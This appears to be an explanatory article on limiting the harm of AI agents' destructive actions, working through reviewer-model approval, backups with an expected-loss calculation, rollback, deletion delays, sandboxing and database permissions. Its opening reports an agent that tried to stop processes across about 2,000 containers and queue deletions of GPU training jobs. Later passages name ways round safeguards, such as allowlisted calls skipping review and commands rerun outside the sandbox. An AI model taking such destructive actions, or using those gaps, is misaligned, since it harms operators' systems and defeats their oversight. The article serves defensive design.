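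During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran.

Having a model review actions uses computing power and delays each reviewed action. It can also interrupt work, because Claude Code refuses an action if the reviewing model gives no usable answer. The setting that sends allowlisted shell commands to the model doesn't cover `delete_records`, so allowlisted calls to that tool would still skip the review.

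### Making mistakes cheaper

Auto mode lets an agent edit most files in the user's project without review because the user can inspect the changes through version control, which limits the harm a bad edit can do. When a command might discard changes that version control hasn't saved, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the result to the reviewing model.

A backup, unlike an allowlist entry, can reduce the damage L in the expected-loss formula. If r is the chance that recovery works and C is what it costs, then

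damage with recovery = r × C + (1 − r) × L

Suppose that losing a table would cost $50,000 and restoring it would cost $200.

| Safeguard | Average damage from a wrong deletion |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| An allowlist entry | $50,000 |
| A copy that works 95% of the time | $2,690 |
| A copy that works 99% of the time | $698 |
| A copy that works 99.9% of the time | $250 |

A reliable copy therefore justifies a lower danger score. In Pan and colleagues' formula, a deletion that the harness can undo might count as an ordinary write and score 7.8 instead of 13.2. That is below the illustrative threshold of 10 used earlier, so the deletion would run without an allowlist entry. If the harness made and checked the copy before each deletion, a failed copy would return the score to 13.2 and a person would have to approve the call, whereas an allowlist entry would let the deletion run even if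 the copy had failed.

The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, which takes storage and a separate account.

Restoring too much can also do damage. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested ways to undo one change to an agent's harness without losing a later, legitimate change. Restoring a full snapshot inevitably failed in all 300 tasks because it also removed the later change. Saving only the part that the first change affected worked best when the system knew exactly what that part was. If the retailer restored last night's backup of the whole database to recover `tmp_returns`, it would lose today's orders. Keeping a separate copy of each table avoids this.

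Some harnesses let an action run and decide afterwards whether to keep it. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an automatic approver considers a command's consequences. If it blocks the command, the harness rolls the command back and tells the agent why. Rollback suits changes to files, but it can't take back an email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that returning an agent to an earlier state can cause it to repeat actions outside the system, unless the harness has recorded which ones the agent already took. If recovery relies on a further action, such as repeating the import, it works only if that action exists and succeeds.

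An operator should know how recovery would work before lowering a risk score because an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) reviews several systems that can reverse an agent's work and finds that people can check the rollback only after the agent has acted. For the nightly clean-up, the retailer could write down and test the restoration steps before approving any deletions.

A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay would help with a database that customers use constantly, but it might be too short for a table that people open only on weekdays. If the agent deleted `tmp_returns` at 3 a.m. on Saturday, the delay would end at 3 a.m. on Monday, before the returns team started work. A week would be safer, but it would use more storage and keep data that a customer had asked the retailer to erase for longer.

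A sandbox can also limit the damage. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only to the working directory by default, and the operating system enforces this limit on any programs the commands start. Commands in the sandbox can then run without a prompt because a mistake can't damage files elsewhere on the computer, though they can still delete the contents of the working directory. Anthropic also says a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, since a gap in either can undermine the other.

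Some of the sandbox's default settings weaken it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside, and an allow rule can approve that request without a prompt. An allowlist entry that seemed safe because of the sandbox can therefore let a command run outside it. Operators can turn off these retries, but some tools don't work inside the sandbox.

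According to Anthropic, the sandbox for shell commands also doesn't cover MCP servers, so it wouldn't contain `delete_records`. Running all of Claude Code in a container would cover an MCP server that runs inside it, but `delete_records` would still need a connection to the retailer's database.

The database account is a better place to limit this tool. If the import creates its temporary tables in a separate area and the agent's account can delete only there, a call on the customers table fails even if an allowlist entry approves it. The retailer has to maintain another account, change the import, and keep more powerful passwords where the agent can't find them. The restriction then justifies a lower risk score because it limits what any call can destroy.

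A recovery plan justifies a lower score only if there is evidence that it works, and published research offers little. *Always-On Agents* found that the systems it surveyed could often detect a problem but could undo it much less often. The survey found no figures for how long recovery takes or how much recent data it loses.

The retailer can collect its own evidence by restoring copied tables to a test database. Twenty successful restorations in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%. At that rate, the average damage in the example would be about $7,000. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of restorations work, the retailer would need about 300 successes without a failure. With one automatic test after each nightly run, this would take less than a year, and the harness could return the score to 13.2 as soon as a test failed.
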